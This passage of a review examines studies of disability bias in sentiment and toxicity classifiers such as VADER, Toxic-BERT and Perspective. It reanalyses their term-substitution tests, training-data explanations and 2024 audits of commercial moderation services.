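| VADER (sentiment) | −0.25* | −0.05* | −0.27* | −0.13* | 0.02 |
| TextBlob (sentiment) | 0.00 | −0.21* | 0.05 | −0.18* | 0.32 |
| Google (sentiment) | −0.04* | −0.02 | −0.09* | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| DistilBERT (sentiment) | −0.13* | −0.15* | −0.44* | −0.41* | −0.12 |
| Toxic-BERT, original (toxicity) | 0.01 | 0.06* | 0.10 | 0.48* | 0.08 |
| Toxic-BERT, unbiased (toxicity) | 0.01 | 0.10* | 0.07 | 0.25* | 0.06 |

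Venkit and colleagues conclude that all six tools are significantly biased against disabled people. Each tool had at least one significant result, but only VADER and DistilBERT had significant results for both everyday and clinical terms. Everyday terms did not significantly change Google's scores, and clinical terms did not significantly change the scores of TextBlob or either version of Toxic-BERT. These four results were not significant on either the templates or social media.

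The paper also reports that statements about disabled people scored 20 percent higher for toxicity than other statements. That figure combines two very different results. In social media sentences, clinical terms scored at most 0.02 higher than words for non-disabled people such as "neurotypical", but everyday terms scored 0.19 or 0.40 higher, depending on the version of Toxic-BERT.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a shift. On the templates, words for non-disabled people and clinical terms each raised the original Toxic-BERT's score by about 0.01, but only the first increase was significant.

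Both studies tested Google's sentiment tool, and neither gives strong evidence that it was reacting to disability in particular, apart from a few terms such as "depression" and "a person with Down's syndrome". In BITS, clinical terms lowered the tool's score by 0.04, but common adjectives such as "good" and "new" lowered it by 0.05. In the Reddit test, the phrase for people without disabilities lowered the score as much as most disability phrases did.

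### Differences between individual terms

The score shifts behind these averages differ greatly from term to term. The next table gives the shift for each term on the templates, for both toxicity classifiers. The terms in the first three rows mean nearly the same thing.

| Clinical term | Original | Unbiased | Everyday term | Original | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| autism spectrum disorder | 0.017 | 0.000 | autistic | 0.059 | 0.115 |
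| hearing loss | 0.003 | −0.002 | deaf | 0.055 | 0.067 |
| visual impairment | 0.001 | 0.011 | blind | 0.020 | −0.001 |
| attention deficit disorder | 0.017 | 0.046 | mentally handicapped | 0.167 | 0.253 |
| depression | 0.002 | −0.003 | physically handicapped | 0.014 | 0.067 |

"Mentally handicapped" accounts for about half of the everyday terms' total effect in both classifiers. Without it, their average shift falls from 0.06 to 0.04 in the original version and from 0.10 to 0.06 in the "unbiased" one. The phrase is dated, and Hutchinson and colleagues list "a handicapped person" as non-recommended, so a somewhat higher score may be reasonable, even though "I have a mentally handicapped friend" is not abusive.

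The results for "autistic" and "deaf" are stronger evidence of bias, because many people describe themselves with these words. They raised the score by 0.055 to 0.115. "Blind" raised it by 0.020 in the original version and not at all in the "unbiased" one, so generalizations about the everyday terms do not hold for all of them.

For autism and deafness, the everyday word raised the score much more than the clinical one. People use "autistic" as an insult online far more often than "autism spectrum disorder", which may explain part of the difference. But the two sets of terms also differ in grammar. *Identification of Bias Against People with Disabilities* (Narayanan Venkit and Wilson, 2021), an earlier version of the study, uses person-first phrasing for the clinical terms, as in "the neighbour with visual impairment", but puts the everyday terms before the noun. The test therefore can't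 separate the effect of the word from the effect of word order. A fairer comparison would include everyday terms after the noun, as in "a neighbour who is deaf".

Among the sentiment tools, VADER and TextBlob gave clearly different results for six of the ten terms. "Deaf" lowered TextBlob's score by 0.34 and left VADER's almost unchanged. "Depression" lowered VADER's by 0.47 and had no effect on TextBlob's. Five terms, including "deaf", "autistic" and "visual impairment", shifted VADER's score by the same 0.012, as expected if its dictionary has no entry for any of them. "Blind" accounts for the whole negative effect of everyday terms in VADER. In TextBlob, "My neighbour is a blind person" scores −0.50, while the same sentence with "tall" scores 0. TextBlob's dictionary presumably scores "blind" as a fault, as in "blind rage", and applies the same value when the word describes a person.

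DistilBERT's scores changed the most. Its average score for "They are parents of a ___ child" was 0.95 with words for non-disabled people and −0.92 with clinical disability terms, a difference of almost the full width of the scale. But this classifier gives few scores near zero, so a mild sentence can jump from one end to the other if the classifier's estimate changes from slightly positive to slightly negative. The rest of the sentence also mattered. In the sentence about the butterfly garden, the average score with everyday disability terms was still 0.87.

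DistilBERT's results are also inconsistent. Its shifts for individual clinical terms average −0.33, but the summary gives −0.13. For everyday terms, the individual shifts average −0.25, but the summary gives −0.15. The other five tools' individual results match their summaries. DistilBERT's shifts are negative in both sets of figures, but their size is uncertain.

### Did the "unbiased" model do better?

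On social media sentences with everyday terms, the original Toxic-BERT gave an average toxicity score of 0.48, and the "unbiased" version gave 0.25. On the templates, however, everyday terms raised the "unbiased" version's score by 0.10, compared with 0.06 for the original.

The two results measure different things, since 0.48 and 0.25 are scores and 0.10 and 0.06 are shifts. Subtracting the scores of the same sentences with words for non-disabled people leaves differences of 0.40 for the original version and 0.19 for the "unbiased" one. The original still looks worse on social media, so the contradiction remains.

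The 0.48 is doubtful. Narayanan Venkit and Wilson tested the same everyday terms on the same number of altered sentences, 1,421 from Reddit and 2,780 from Twitter. The original version averaged 0.22 on the Reddit sentences and 0.30 on the Twitter ones, so its overall average must fall between those figures. Weighted by the number of sentences, it is about 0.27, almost the same as the "unbiased" version's 0.25. The later paper does not explain the difference. The sentences or the software may have changed, or one of the figures may be wrong.

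The earlier paper also appears to contain a copying error. Its Reddit results for VADER, TextBlob and DistilBERT match VADER's results for the first three templates digit for digit. The toxicity results don't show this duplication, but they come from the same table.

These results show at most that the "unbiased" training did not remove the effect for "autistic", "deaf" or "mentally handicapped". They do not show which version is better for comments about disability in general. For the three everyday terms that do not contain "handicapped", the average template shifts are close, at about 0.04 for the original version and 0.06 for the "unbiased" one.

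### How much the BITS sentences can show

Narayanan Venkit and Wilson made the 4,201 social media sentences from only 211 originals (70 Reddit sentences and 141 tweets), repeating each with 20 different terms, so a few unusual originals could noticeably affect the averages. The later paper reports the same numbers of altered sentences, so it very probably used the same originals, although the collection dates it gives are a year later.

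Automatically replacing "disability" or "disabled" can also produce nonsense. In an invented example, "I applied for disability last year", which in American English means applying for benefits, would become "I applied for deaf last year". Venkit and colleagues say they corrected the grammar of the templates, but don't mention doing so for the social media sentences.

The templates have a different weakness. The emotion words include "disgusted" and "repulsed", so one template produces "They were disgusted because of the autistic neighbour". Many readers would find this offensive but would not object in the same way to "They were disgusted because of the neighbour", so a higher toxicity score may be correct. The paper gives toxicity results for all ten templates together, so a reader can't tell how much of the shift came from harmless sentences like the one about the butterfly garden.

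The label distances for the original Toxic-BERT were 0.93 for clinical terms and 0.92 for everyday ones. For the "unbiased" version, they were 0.82 for both. These distances are probably high because both versions flagged so few of these mild sentences. For example, if just 14 sentences were flagged before or after the swap, and only one of them was flagged both times, the distance would be 0.93.

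The distances also don't separate terms that barely changed the score from terms that changed it a lot. In the "unbiased" version, everyday terms had ten times the average shift of clinical terms but the same label distance. The paper gives neither the threshold nor the number of sentences that scored above it, so these distances are not evidence that sites would hold back many comments.

The paper's text gives VADER a label distance of 0.17 for clinical terms and 0.47 for everyday ones, but its table gives the reverse. The table is probably right, because clinical terms lowered VADER's scores five times as much as everyday ones did.

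### Tests from 2025 and 2026

*Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (2025), a study of attacks on people with mental illness in text generated by the language model Mistral, criticizes most research on disability bias as "a step or two behind" the technology. That criticism is fair for tests of VADER and TextBlob, but less so for tests of Toxic-BERT, since many researchers still use the Detoxify library.

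A 2025 audit came close to repeating the substitution tests on current commercial services. Hartmann and colleagues swapped identity terms in tens of thousands of sentences and ran them through Perspective and the moderation services of OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft between March and July 2024. Terms for most minority groups raised the scores, with an average shift of 0.24 for "gay". They could draw no reliable conclusion about disability because their real-world dataset, HateXplain, had very few suitable sentences and they found none in the templates that Dixon and colleagues wrote at Jigsaw. Those templates do include "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed", but Hartmann and colleagues probably missed these because their word pairs used "disabled" and "disability".

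The audit's researchers also looked for words that pushed harmless sentences over the threshold. They masked different words in sentences that a service had wrongly flagged and recorded how the score changed. "Disabled" and "mentally" were among the words that contributed most to the scores in ToxiGen, a dataset of largely machine-written statements about minority groups. This supports the idea that disability terms can raise scores in commercial tools. But the researchers tested only wrongly flagged sentences, so the results don't show how often this happens or how large the average shift is.

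Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, ran a swap test on much newer classifiers. In September 2026 they asked four large language models from Chinese companies to judge whether statements were hateful. They took 421 templates from HateCheck, a set of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, and filled each one with each of seven groups in turn, including disabled people. For every template, they compared the errors for one group with the average for the other six.

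All four models had a balanced accuracy of at least 0.95 on the full HateCheck set. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful statements caught and the share of harmless ones passed. The models missed hateful statements about disabled people roughly as often as the same statements about other groups. The clearest gap was in one model, which was 8.3 percentage points more likely to miss a hateful statement when it was about women. Differences between groups in how often harmless statements were flagged largely disappeared when the sentences were identical except for the group named.

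This is encouraging, but it doesn't contradict the earlier studies. Wang and Song compared disabled people with other groups that often face abuse, such as Muslims and gay people. If naming any of the seven groups made a model more likely to flag a comment, this comparison would not reveal it, whereas a comparison with "a tall person" might. They also counted yes-or-no verdicts, so they would have missed a score that rose from 0.1 to 0.4. Only 96 of the templates were harmless, and the margin of error for over-flagging was several percentage points in at least one case, so the test could have missed a small effect.

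Nobody appears to have published a retest of the 56 phrases on later versions of Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues, in their 2026 review, criticize Jigsaw for retraining the tool without notice, so the 2019 shifts may not hold for the current version. It could be less sensitive to disability terms, or sensitive to different ones.

### Other languages

Both main studies used only English, which both teams name as a limitation. Hutchinson and colleagues add that their phrase lists reflect US norms. The closest work beyond English seems to be *Disability Across Cultures* (2025), which audits ableism in Western and Indic large language models rather than the scores of toxicity classifiers.

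Repeating the tests in another language would take more than translating the phrases. The Reddit method depends on a short, fixed list of pronouns to replace, and Prabhakaran and colleagues point out that Japanese and Malay don't have one. In languages such as German, articles and adjectives have to change to match the new phrase. The German word for "disabled", "behindert", is also a common playground insult, so it might raise a comment's score more in a classifier trained on German comments than "disabled" does in an English one. Perspective gave German text higher scores than English text in 2022, so a harmless German comment about disability would be closer to a site's threshold even if the term added no more to the score than it does in English.

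## How classifiers come to link disability with toxicity

The substitution tests show that a disability term can raise a toxicity score by itself. When Venkit and colleagues removed the group words from their social media sentences, the scores were neutral, so the subject of the conversations was not the main cause. But these tests don't show where a classifier learned the association.

Toxicity classifiers learn from comments that people have rated, and many start from a language model already trained on much more text. The link between disability and toxicity could come from the comments, the raters or the language model. The best experiment on this question concerns words such as "gay", so applying its results to disability takes some inference.

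### How a word becomes a cue for abuse

Dixon and colleagues trained a classifier on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. The word "gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. From such figures one can estimate how many of the comments containing a word were toxic:

share toxic among comments with the word = (share of toxic comments with the word × toxic share of all comments) / share of all comments with the word.

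About 9.6 percent of the comments in the study's general test set were toxic. If the same was true of the training comments, about 58 percent of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005). The last column of the table gives the same estimate for other words. These estimates are rough because the published percentages are rounded.

| Term | In toxic comments | In all comments | Estimated toxic share |
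|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| atheist | 0.09% | 0.1% | 9% |

A program that classified comments by the word "gay" alone would be right more often than not if it labeled them toxic. A neural network can also use the rest of the sentence, but training adjusts it only when its output differs from the label. If few harmless comments in the training data contain the word, the network is rarely corrected and continues to associate the word with abuse.

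The classifier also has few examples of rare words to learn from. "Transgender" appeared in 0.02 percent of the comments, or about 26, so a few angry users could largely determine what the classifier learned about it.

### The experiment with added text

To test whether this imbalance caused the high scores, Dixon and colleagues added harmless text containing the most affected words. They took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless. A check of 1,000 passages found that 99.5 percent were. For each word, they added enough passages to bring the share of text containing it that was toxic down to the average. They did this separately for short and long comments, because short comments were more often toxic.

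More training data might improve a classifier regardless of what the data contains, so the researchers also trained a control version with 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia. They trained each version ten times because two training runs on the same data can give slightly different classifiers.

They then tested all three versions on 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic. For each identity term *t*, they compared the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless sentences wrongly flagged, with the rate for all terms together, and added up the differences:

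false positive equality difference = Σ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

A lower sum means the classifier treats the terms more alike. The table also gives the corresponding sum for false negatives and the AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments. AUC is the chance that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one.

| Version of the classifier | False positive sum | False negative sum | AUC on ordinary comments |
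|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| Random text added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| Harmless text with identity terms added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

The targeted text reduced the false positive sum by 29 percent, while the random text did not reduce it. This is good evidence that the shortage of harmless examples caused part of the bias. The classifier ranked ordinary comments about as well as before.

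The study tested about 50 terms, and no difference can be larger than 1, so the sum for a single classifier could not reach 74.13. The figure is probably the total for all ten training runs. If so, the average difference per term fell from about 0.15 to about 0.11, and most of the bias remained. Encyclopedia prose may be a poor substitute for harmless comments, or the bias may have had other causes as well.

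The only disability terms in the templates were "blind", "deaf" and "paralyzed", so the experiment did not cover mental illness or autism. Dixon and colleagues charted the error rates for these three terms, but their table of word frequencies in toxic comments includes none of them. They added text only for the words with the most uneven distributions, so they may have added none for disability. The experiment shows how a classifier can learn to treat an identity term as a sign of abuse, but it does not show that the classifier learned to treat "deaf" this way.

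Jigsaw later used the same method on Perspective. Borkan and colleagues compared Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, whose training data included extra harmless text. They used template sentences to measure how often a harmless sentence with an identity term scored lower than a toxic sentence about another group. For "homosexual", the rate rose from 43 percent with the first model to 91 percent with the sixth, and for "gay" it rose from 57 to 84 percent.

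The improvement on real comments was mainly in short ones, for which Jigsaw had added the most text. Results did not improve for comments about Black and Asian people, groups for which Jigsaw had added no text. Jigsaw may have changed other things between the two models, so this is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, but it fits the same explanation.

The sixth model was Perspective's latest in March 2019. Hutchinson and colleagues published their scores for the "I am a ..." sentences that October. They probably tested the sixth model or one close to it. If so, the high scores for disability remained after Jigsaw had begun to correct the problem for other groups.

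### Comments about mental illness

A classifier could learn to treat mentions of disability as a sign of abuse in the same way, if people often mention disability in toxic comments and seldom in harmless ones. The largest public source of evidence is the dataset Borkan and colleagues released, which contains comments from Civil Comments, a commenting platform that closed in 2017. Raters who marked which groups a comment mentioned had four options for disability: physical disability, intellectual or learning disability, psychiatric disability or mental illness, and other disability.

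Hutchinson and colleagues found 4,889 comments labeled as mentioning psychiatric or mental illness. Of these, 1,030 (21 percent) were toxic, compared with 8 percent of the whole dataset. Each of the other three disability categories had fewer than 100 comments. The dataset therefore contains almost no evidence of how people write about deafness or blindness, which had some of the highest scores in the "I am a ..." sentences.

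The gap between 21 and 8 percent also overstates how unusual comments mentioning mental illness are, because comments that mention any group of people tend to be more toxic than average, as figures from Borkan and colleagues show.

| Comments that mention | Toxic |
|---|---|
| Anything (whole dataset) | 8% |
| Women | 14% |
| Men | 15% |
| Mental illness | 21% |
| Transgender people | 21% |
| Heterosexual people | 23% |
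| Gay or lesbian people | 28% |

Comments about mental illness were toxic about one and a half times as often as comments about women, rather than more than two and a half times as often. The comments with group labels are also not a random sample, because the researchers used earlier models to select some that were likely to mention a group.

Some of the 1,030 toxic comments may not be about people with a mental illness. A rater could reasonably mark "Are you mentally ill or just stupid?" as mentioning mental illness, although the writer is only insulting an opponent. This makes little difference to a classifier, since the words "mentally ill" still appear in a comment labeled toxic. But it means that the 21 percent partly measures how often people use mental illness as an insult.

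### Homelessness, guns and drugs

Hutchinson and colleagues also looked at which words are unusually common in comments that mention mental illness. They compared these comments with others, using equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments in each group. To avoid discarding harmless comments about mental illness, they repeated randomly chosen toxic ones until there were 3,859 of each. They drew another 3,859 toxic and 3,859 harmless comments from the rest of the data, for a total of 15,436.

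For every word and pair of adjacent words, they calculated a log-odds ratio. In simplified form, if a word makes up a share *p* of all words in the comments about mental illness and a share *q* in the other comments, then

log-odds ratio = ln [ (*p* / (1 − *p*)) / (*q* / (1 − *q*)) ].

Dividing the ratio by its standard error gives a score, and a score above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. A word that appears 300 times per 100,000 words in one group and 100 times in the other scores about 9.5. A word that appears three times in one group and once in the other has the same ratio but scores below 1, because a difference based on so few cases could easily be chance. The score therefore measures how certain the difference is as well as how large it is.

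Names for the condition, such as "mentally ill" (23.1), scored highest. The top 100 terms also included words for treatment, such as "help" (9.7), and for facilities, such as "hospital" (6.3). Among words about social problems, "homeless" scored 12.2, "guns" 8.4, "drugs" 6.2 and "police" 4.8.

These scores are somewhat too high. The calculation counts each repeated comment as new evidence, and each toxic comment about mental illness appears almost four times on average. Correcting for this could roughly halve some scores, which would leave "homeless" well above 1.96 but bring the lowest-scoring words on the list much closer to it.

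More seriously, the method does not show whether the words come from toxic comments. "The city should fund more beds for homeless people with mental illness" would raise the score for "homeless" just as an insult would. The analysis shows that people often discuss mental illness together with unpleasant subjects. That could easily explain a lower sentiment score, but it explains a higher toxicity score less directly. Hutchinson and colleagues say only that these associations may contribute to the biases they measured.

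The "unbiased" version of Toxic-BERT offers a partial check because its developers trained it on this dataset. In tests by Venkit and colleagues, "mentally handicapped" raised its toxicity score by 0.25, but "depression" did not raise it. If the classifier had learned to associate the subject of mental illness with abuse, "depression" should have had some effect. It may instead have learned to associate particular words with abuse. "Mentally" has a log-odds score of 10.4 and also stood out in the 2025 audit of commercial services, while "depression" is not among the ten condition terms that Hutchinson and colleagues list. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and "handicapped" may account for part of the rise.

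### The people who rated the comments

The toxic shares above depend on raters' judgments. If 21 percent of comments about mental illness are labeled toxic, the writers may have been ruder than usual, or the raters may have judged comments on that subject more harshly. The labels alone can't separate the two. Borkan and colleagues name both as possible sources of bias, along with the way developers choose which comments to label, but they measured only the combined result.

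Raters' attitudes could affect their labels because the instructions allowed a comment to count as toxic without being rude, if it seemed likely to make people leave the discussion. A polite, frank description of a psychotic episode or a leaking colostomy bag might make some readers uncomfortable enough to leave, so a rater could call it toxic. How often this happened is unknown.

One study on Jigsaw's research list found that raters' identity had a statistically significant effect on how they rated comments about identity. The study also compared classifiers trained on labels from different groups of raters. If disabled people judge comments about disability differently, a panel with few disabled raters would mostly hide the difference, because one rater out of ten can change a comment's label by only 0.1.

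Hartmann and colleagues report in their 2026 review that Jigsaw did not document who rated Perspective's training comments, where all the comments came from or exactly how they were labeled. Outsiders could therefore measure a bias but not trace it to the raters, their instructions or the comments. Hartmann and colleagues make this point about African American English, but it applies equally to disability.

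### Associations in pretrained language models

Many newer classifiers build on a pretrained language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict missing words. Developers then train it further on rated comments. BERT is one such model and is the basis for Toxic-BERT and the sentiment classifier DistilBERT. It was trained on text that nobody had rated for toxicity, so any association between disability and negative words in BERT was there before raters had any influence.

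Hutchinson and colleagues tested BERT by having it complete sentences such as "A person with epilepsy is ___" and "My sibling who is deaf is ___". They used the recommended phrases and took BERT's ten most likely words for each blank. Then they put each word into "A person is ___" and ran that sentence through Google's sentiment classifier. Leaving out the disability phrase kept it from affecting the score. The table gives the share of BERT's words that produced a negative score.

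| Phrase type | Share of negative words |
|---|---|
| Mobility | 0.35 |
| Cerebral palsy | 0.34 |
| Short stature | 0.34 |
| Sight | 0.29 |
| Hearing | 0.28 |
| Physical | 0.23 |
| Unspecified disability | 0.20 |
| Chronic illness | 0.19 |
| Mental health | 0.19 |
| *Without a disability* | 0.18 |
| Epilepsy | 0.16 |
| Cognitive | 0.14 |
| Down's syndrome | 0.09 |

Phrases for nine of the twelve types of disability produced a higher share of negative words than "a person without a disability", though for mental health and chronic illness the difference was only 0.01. The share was lower for epilepsy, cognitive disabilities and Down's syndrome. For Down's syndrome it was half that for "a person without a disability", but this comes from a single phrase and some 70 to 80 predicted words, so the difference is about seven words.

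Many of the negative words describe things that people do to someone else. Among those that BERT suggested only for disability phrases, "punished" made up 29 percent, followed by "forbidden", "cursed" and "banned" at about 9 percent each. BERT could have learned some of these associations from reports of discrimination. The sentence "A wheelchair user is banned" is negative but not insulting, so such an association does not necessarily make a sentence more toxic.

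The results also do not match Perspective's. Phrases about mobility and cerebral palsy had the most negative completions but slightly lowered Perspective's toxicity score. Across the twelve types of disability, there is almost no correlation (about −0.1) between the share of negative words and the average toxicity shift for the same phrases. The mismatch is not very surprising, since nothing indicates that the 2019 Perspective model used BERT.

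For classifiers built on BERT, the link is more plausible but still unproven. Further training on rated comments can strengthen, weaken or replace an association. To measure the language model's contribution, researchers would have to train classifiers on the same comments but start from different language models.

### Word lists with fixed scores

Some sentiment tools, such as VADER, score text using a list of rated words instead of learning from comments. Ten people rated each of the 7,517 words and emoticons on VADER's list from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive), according to *Utilizing Neural Networks and Linguistic Metadata for Early Detection of Depression Indications* (2018). VADER uses the average rating for each word, according to vaderSentiment's *Resources and Dataset Descriptions*. vaderSentiment's *About the Scoring* explains that the tool adds up the values of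 the words in a sentence, adjusts them by a set of rules and converts the total to a scale from −1 to +1.

Other word lists work similarly. In the copy of AFINN in Apache's code repository, for example, "ability" has a value of 2 and "ache" a value of −2, regardless of the sentence they appear in.

VADER's results for disability follow from this design. Narayanan Venkit and Wilson found that VADER gave its lowest scores to "depression" and "attention deficit disorder". "I have a friend" contains nothing negative, so a negative score for "I have a friend with depression" has to come from the value of "depression". In "hearing loss", the negative word is probably "loss". The surrounding sentence made little difference. Venkit and colleagues got the same average VADER score for the clinical terms, −0.31, in four of the five neutral BITS templates.

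Rating "depression" as negative is reasonable if the question is whether depression is pleasant, but it is a mistake to apply that rating to a sentence about a person who has it. VADER can rate "a deaf friend" as neutral and "a friend with hearing loss" as negative, because "deaf" hardly changes the score.

Venkit and colleagues attribute the bias in all the tools they tested to associations learned in training. That can't be right for VADER, whose values come directly from human ratings of single words. A developer trying to fix the bias can change VADER's treatment of "depression" by editing one number, whereas a neural network has no single entry for the word.

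### How far the evidence reaches Perspective

The explanation for Perspective's scores for disability terms remains an inference. The Wikipedia experiment shows that a shortage of harmless examples can raise the scores of identity terms, and the Civil Comments data show that comments about mental illness are toxic more often than average. But Borkan and colleagues used the Civil Comments data to test Perspective's sixth model. That would have been a poor test if Jigsaw had trained the model on the same comments, so the model probably learned any link between mental illness and toxicity from other text.

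Even this indirect evidence is missing for "deaf" and "blind". Harmless comments about deaf people may have been too rare in the training data to outweigh a few insults such as "Are you deaf?". The classifier may also have treated "deaf" like other words that appear in similar sentences, including insults. Both explanations fit the score of 0.44 for "I am a deaf person".

To distinguish between them, researchers could count how often "deaf" appears in toxic and harmless training comments, add harmless comments that contain the word, retrain the classifier and repeat the substitution test. Only Jigsaw could do this for Perspective, but outside researchers could do it for Toxic-BERT because its training comments are public.

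## How often commercial tools misjudge comments about disability

A score shift measures how far a disability term moves a toxicity score, but not how many comments a tool misclassifies at a given threshold. To count those mistakes, researchers run the tool on texts that people have already labeled hateful or harmless and compare its results with the labels.

Around 2024, two teams measured how often several commercial tools misjudge comments, and the results for disability varied widely by tool. Google's text moderation service was worse than random guessing at ranking hateful sentences about disability above harmless ones. OpenAI's service did this well and, in one test, flagged almost no harmless sentences. Perspective rarely flagged harmless sentences in a dataset of subtle insults, but it missed three-quarters of the hateful ones.

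### False positives, false negatives and AUC

The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that a tool flags, and the false negative rate is the share of toxic or hateful comments that it misses. Both rates depend on the threshold. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 (100 percent), and random scores give about 0.5.

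The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of flagged comments that are harmless. Suppose a site receives 950 harmless comments and 50 toxic ones, and its tool has a false positive rate of 5 percent and a false negative rate of 20 percent. The tool flags about 48 harmless comments and 40 toxic ones, so more than half of the flagged comments are harmless.

The next table uses invented scores for eight comments and a threshold of 0.5.

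| Comments | Scores of harmless ones | Scores of toxic ones | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About deafness | 0.40, 0.60 | 0.70, 0.90 | 50% | 0% |
| About other things | 0.10, 0.20 | 0.45, 0.80 | 0% | 50% |

Within each row the ranking is perfect, because both toxic comments score higher than both harmless ones. The problem appears only when one compares the rows. Borkan and colleagues therefore defined three separate measures, in which "subgroup" means the comments about the group, "background" means all the others, and "positive" means toxic:

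- **Subgroup AUC** compares toxic and harmless comments about the group. Here it is 1.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments about other things with harmless comments about the group. Here it is 0.75, because the harmless comment at 0.60 outranks the toxic one at 0.45. A low value is a sign of over-flagging.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments about other things with toxic comments about the group. Here it is 1. A low value is a sign of under-flagging.

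Pinned AUC, an older measure from Dixon and colleagues, is a single AUC calculated on a dataset in which half the comments are about the group and half are a random sample of all comments. If the second row of the table serves as the random sample, 15 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, so the pinned AUC is 0.94. When toxic comments make up the same share of both halves, the pinned AUC is the average of the three comparisons above and a fourth among the other comments.

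This classifier flagged half of the harmless comments about deafness despite a pinned AUC of 0.94. Because the score is an average, it doesn't show which comparison went wrong. In *Watching the Watchers*, a pilot for the larger 2025 audit, Hartmann, Oueslati and Staufer (2024) acknowledge that the measure has pitfalls, which its inventors also described, but consider it the best available measure that does not depend on a threshold.

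### Perspective in December 2020

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) reports an early test of a commercial tool on hate against disabled people. To decide what to test, the team reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 people at 16 organizations that deal with online hate. Wang and Song later gave the team's test sentences to Chinese language models.

With a threshold of 0.5, Perspective's identity attack score correctly classified 79.8 percent of the 421 sentences that mentioned disabled people, and between 79.6 and 80.8 percent of the same sentences about the other six groups. This is only slightly better than flagging every sentence, which would have been right 77 percent of the time because, according to Wang and Song, only 96 of the 421 sentence templates are harmless.

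Most of Perspective's mistakes were false positives. Over the whole test set, it caught 89.5 percent of hateful sentences but passed only 48.2 percent of harmless ones. It flagged 16 percent of neutral statements about a group, such as "I live with two ...", and 46 percent of positive ones, such as "I love ...". It also flagged 84 percent of sentences that quoted an insult to condemn it. These figures combine all seven groups, so the rates for sentences about disabled people alone may have been higher or lower.

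The other classifiers made very different mistakes. SiftNinja, a commercial tool from Two Hat, correctly classified 23.0 percent of the sentences about disabled people, almost exactly what a tool would achieve by flagging nothing. Röttger and colleagues also trained the language model BERT on two collections of tweets. One version correctly classified 71.0 percent of the same sentences and the other only 37.1 percent. Even if all the second version's correct answers were on hateful sentences, it missed more than half of the hateful sentences about disabled people. The two versions had the same design, so the difference came from the training tweets.

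### Five tools in 2024

For their 2025 audit, Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to Perspective and the four other services between March and August 2024. They used four datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts:

- **ToxiGen** contains largely machine-written sentences, many of them hateful without using slurs.
- **Civil Comments** contains longer comments by real people.
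- **HateXplain** contains short posts by real people, with more explicit hate.
- **SBIC** (Social Bias Inference Corpus) contains posts that rely on stereotypes and implication.

The audit gives results for disability on ToxiGen (882 sentences) and Civil Comments (1,048 comments). The table shows these results next to each tool's error rates for all of ToxiGen, because the audit does not give error rates for disability alone.

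| Tool | Pinned AUC for disability, ToxiGen | Pinned AUC for disability, Civil Comments | False positive rate, all of ToxiGen | False negative rate, all of ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93% | 83% | 5.6% | 33.2% (doubtful) |
| Perspective | 82% | 95% | 1.2% | 75.4% |
| Amazon | 80% | 96% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Microsoft | 68% | 67% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| Google | 41% | 45% | 39.1% | 35.5% |

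The audit's false negative rate for OpenAI, 33.2 percent, does not fit its other results. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, that rate and the false positive rate of 5.6 percent would mean an accuracy of 80.6 percent, but the audit gives 70.3 percent. The pilot's false negative rate for OpenAI on the same dataset, 56.0 percent, fits much better, so OpenAI's service probably missed more than half of the hateful sentences.

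Hartmann and colleagues conclude that moderation is markedly less accurate for some groups, including disabled people. On pinned AUC, this is clearly true only of Google, for which disability was the lowest-scoring of the eight groups in both datasets. Disability was the highest-scoring group for OpenAI on ToxiGen, at 93 percent, and for Amazon on Civil Comments, at 96 percent.

The Civil Comments results may overstate how well some tools perform. In the pilot, Hartmann and colleagues suspected that Amazon had trained its service on these comments, because the service performed much better on them than on other texts. Jigsaw published the dataset, so later versions of Perspective may have had the same advantage. ToxiGen is probably the harder and more informative test, although its machine-written sentences may differ from what people post.

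Some of the apparent errors were mistakes in the datasets' labels. Two of the auditors reread 2,014 texts, a 5 percent sample of the tools' errors on ToxiGen and HateXplain. They judged about 13 percent of Perspective's supposed false positives to be hateful, and roughly 7 to 12 percent of each tool's supposed misses to be harmless. The true error rates are therefore probably somewhat lower than the published ones.

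### Why Google did so badly

On ToxiGen, Google's service had false positive rates of up to 99 percent for sentences about disabled people and Jewish people, but it is unclear from the audit which group had the 99 percent rate. The tool flagged 385 of the 400 sentences about Jewish people, half of them hateful, so it must have flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. The rate for disability was evidently also high, but its exact value is unknown.

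To get a pinned AUC of 41 percent, Google's tool must often have given harmless sentences about disability higher scores than hateful ones. Adding the same amount to the score of every sentence about disability would not lower the AUC that far. Google's AUC for all of ToxiGen was 65 percent. If the tool ranked sentences that well within each half of the pinned dataset, but scored every sentence about disability above every other sentence, the four comparisons would give 65, 65, 0 and 100 percent, an average of about 58 percent.

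Google's categories may be the reason, since they include "health" and "religion and belief" as well as "toxic". Hartmann and colleagues chose the categories that best matched each dataset and used the highest score among them. They list "health" and "religion and belief" for Google, though perhaps not every listed category counted toward the verdicts. If "health" did count, a sentence about physiotherapy would score high and a crude insult might not.

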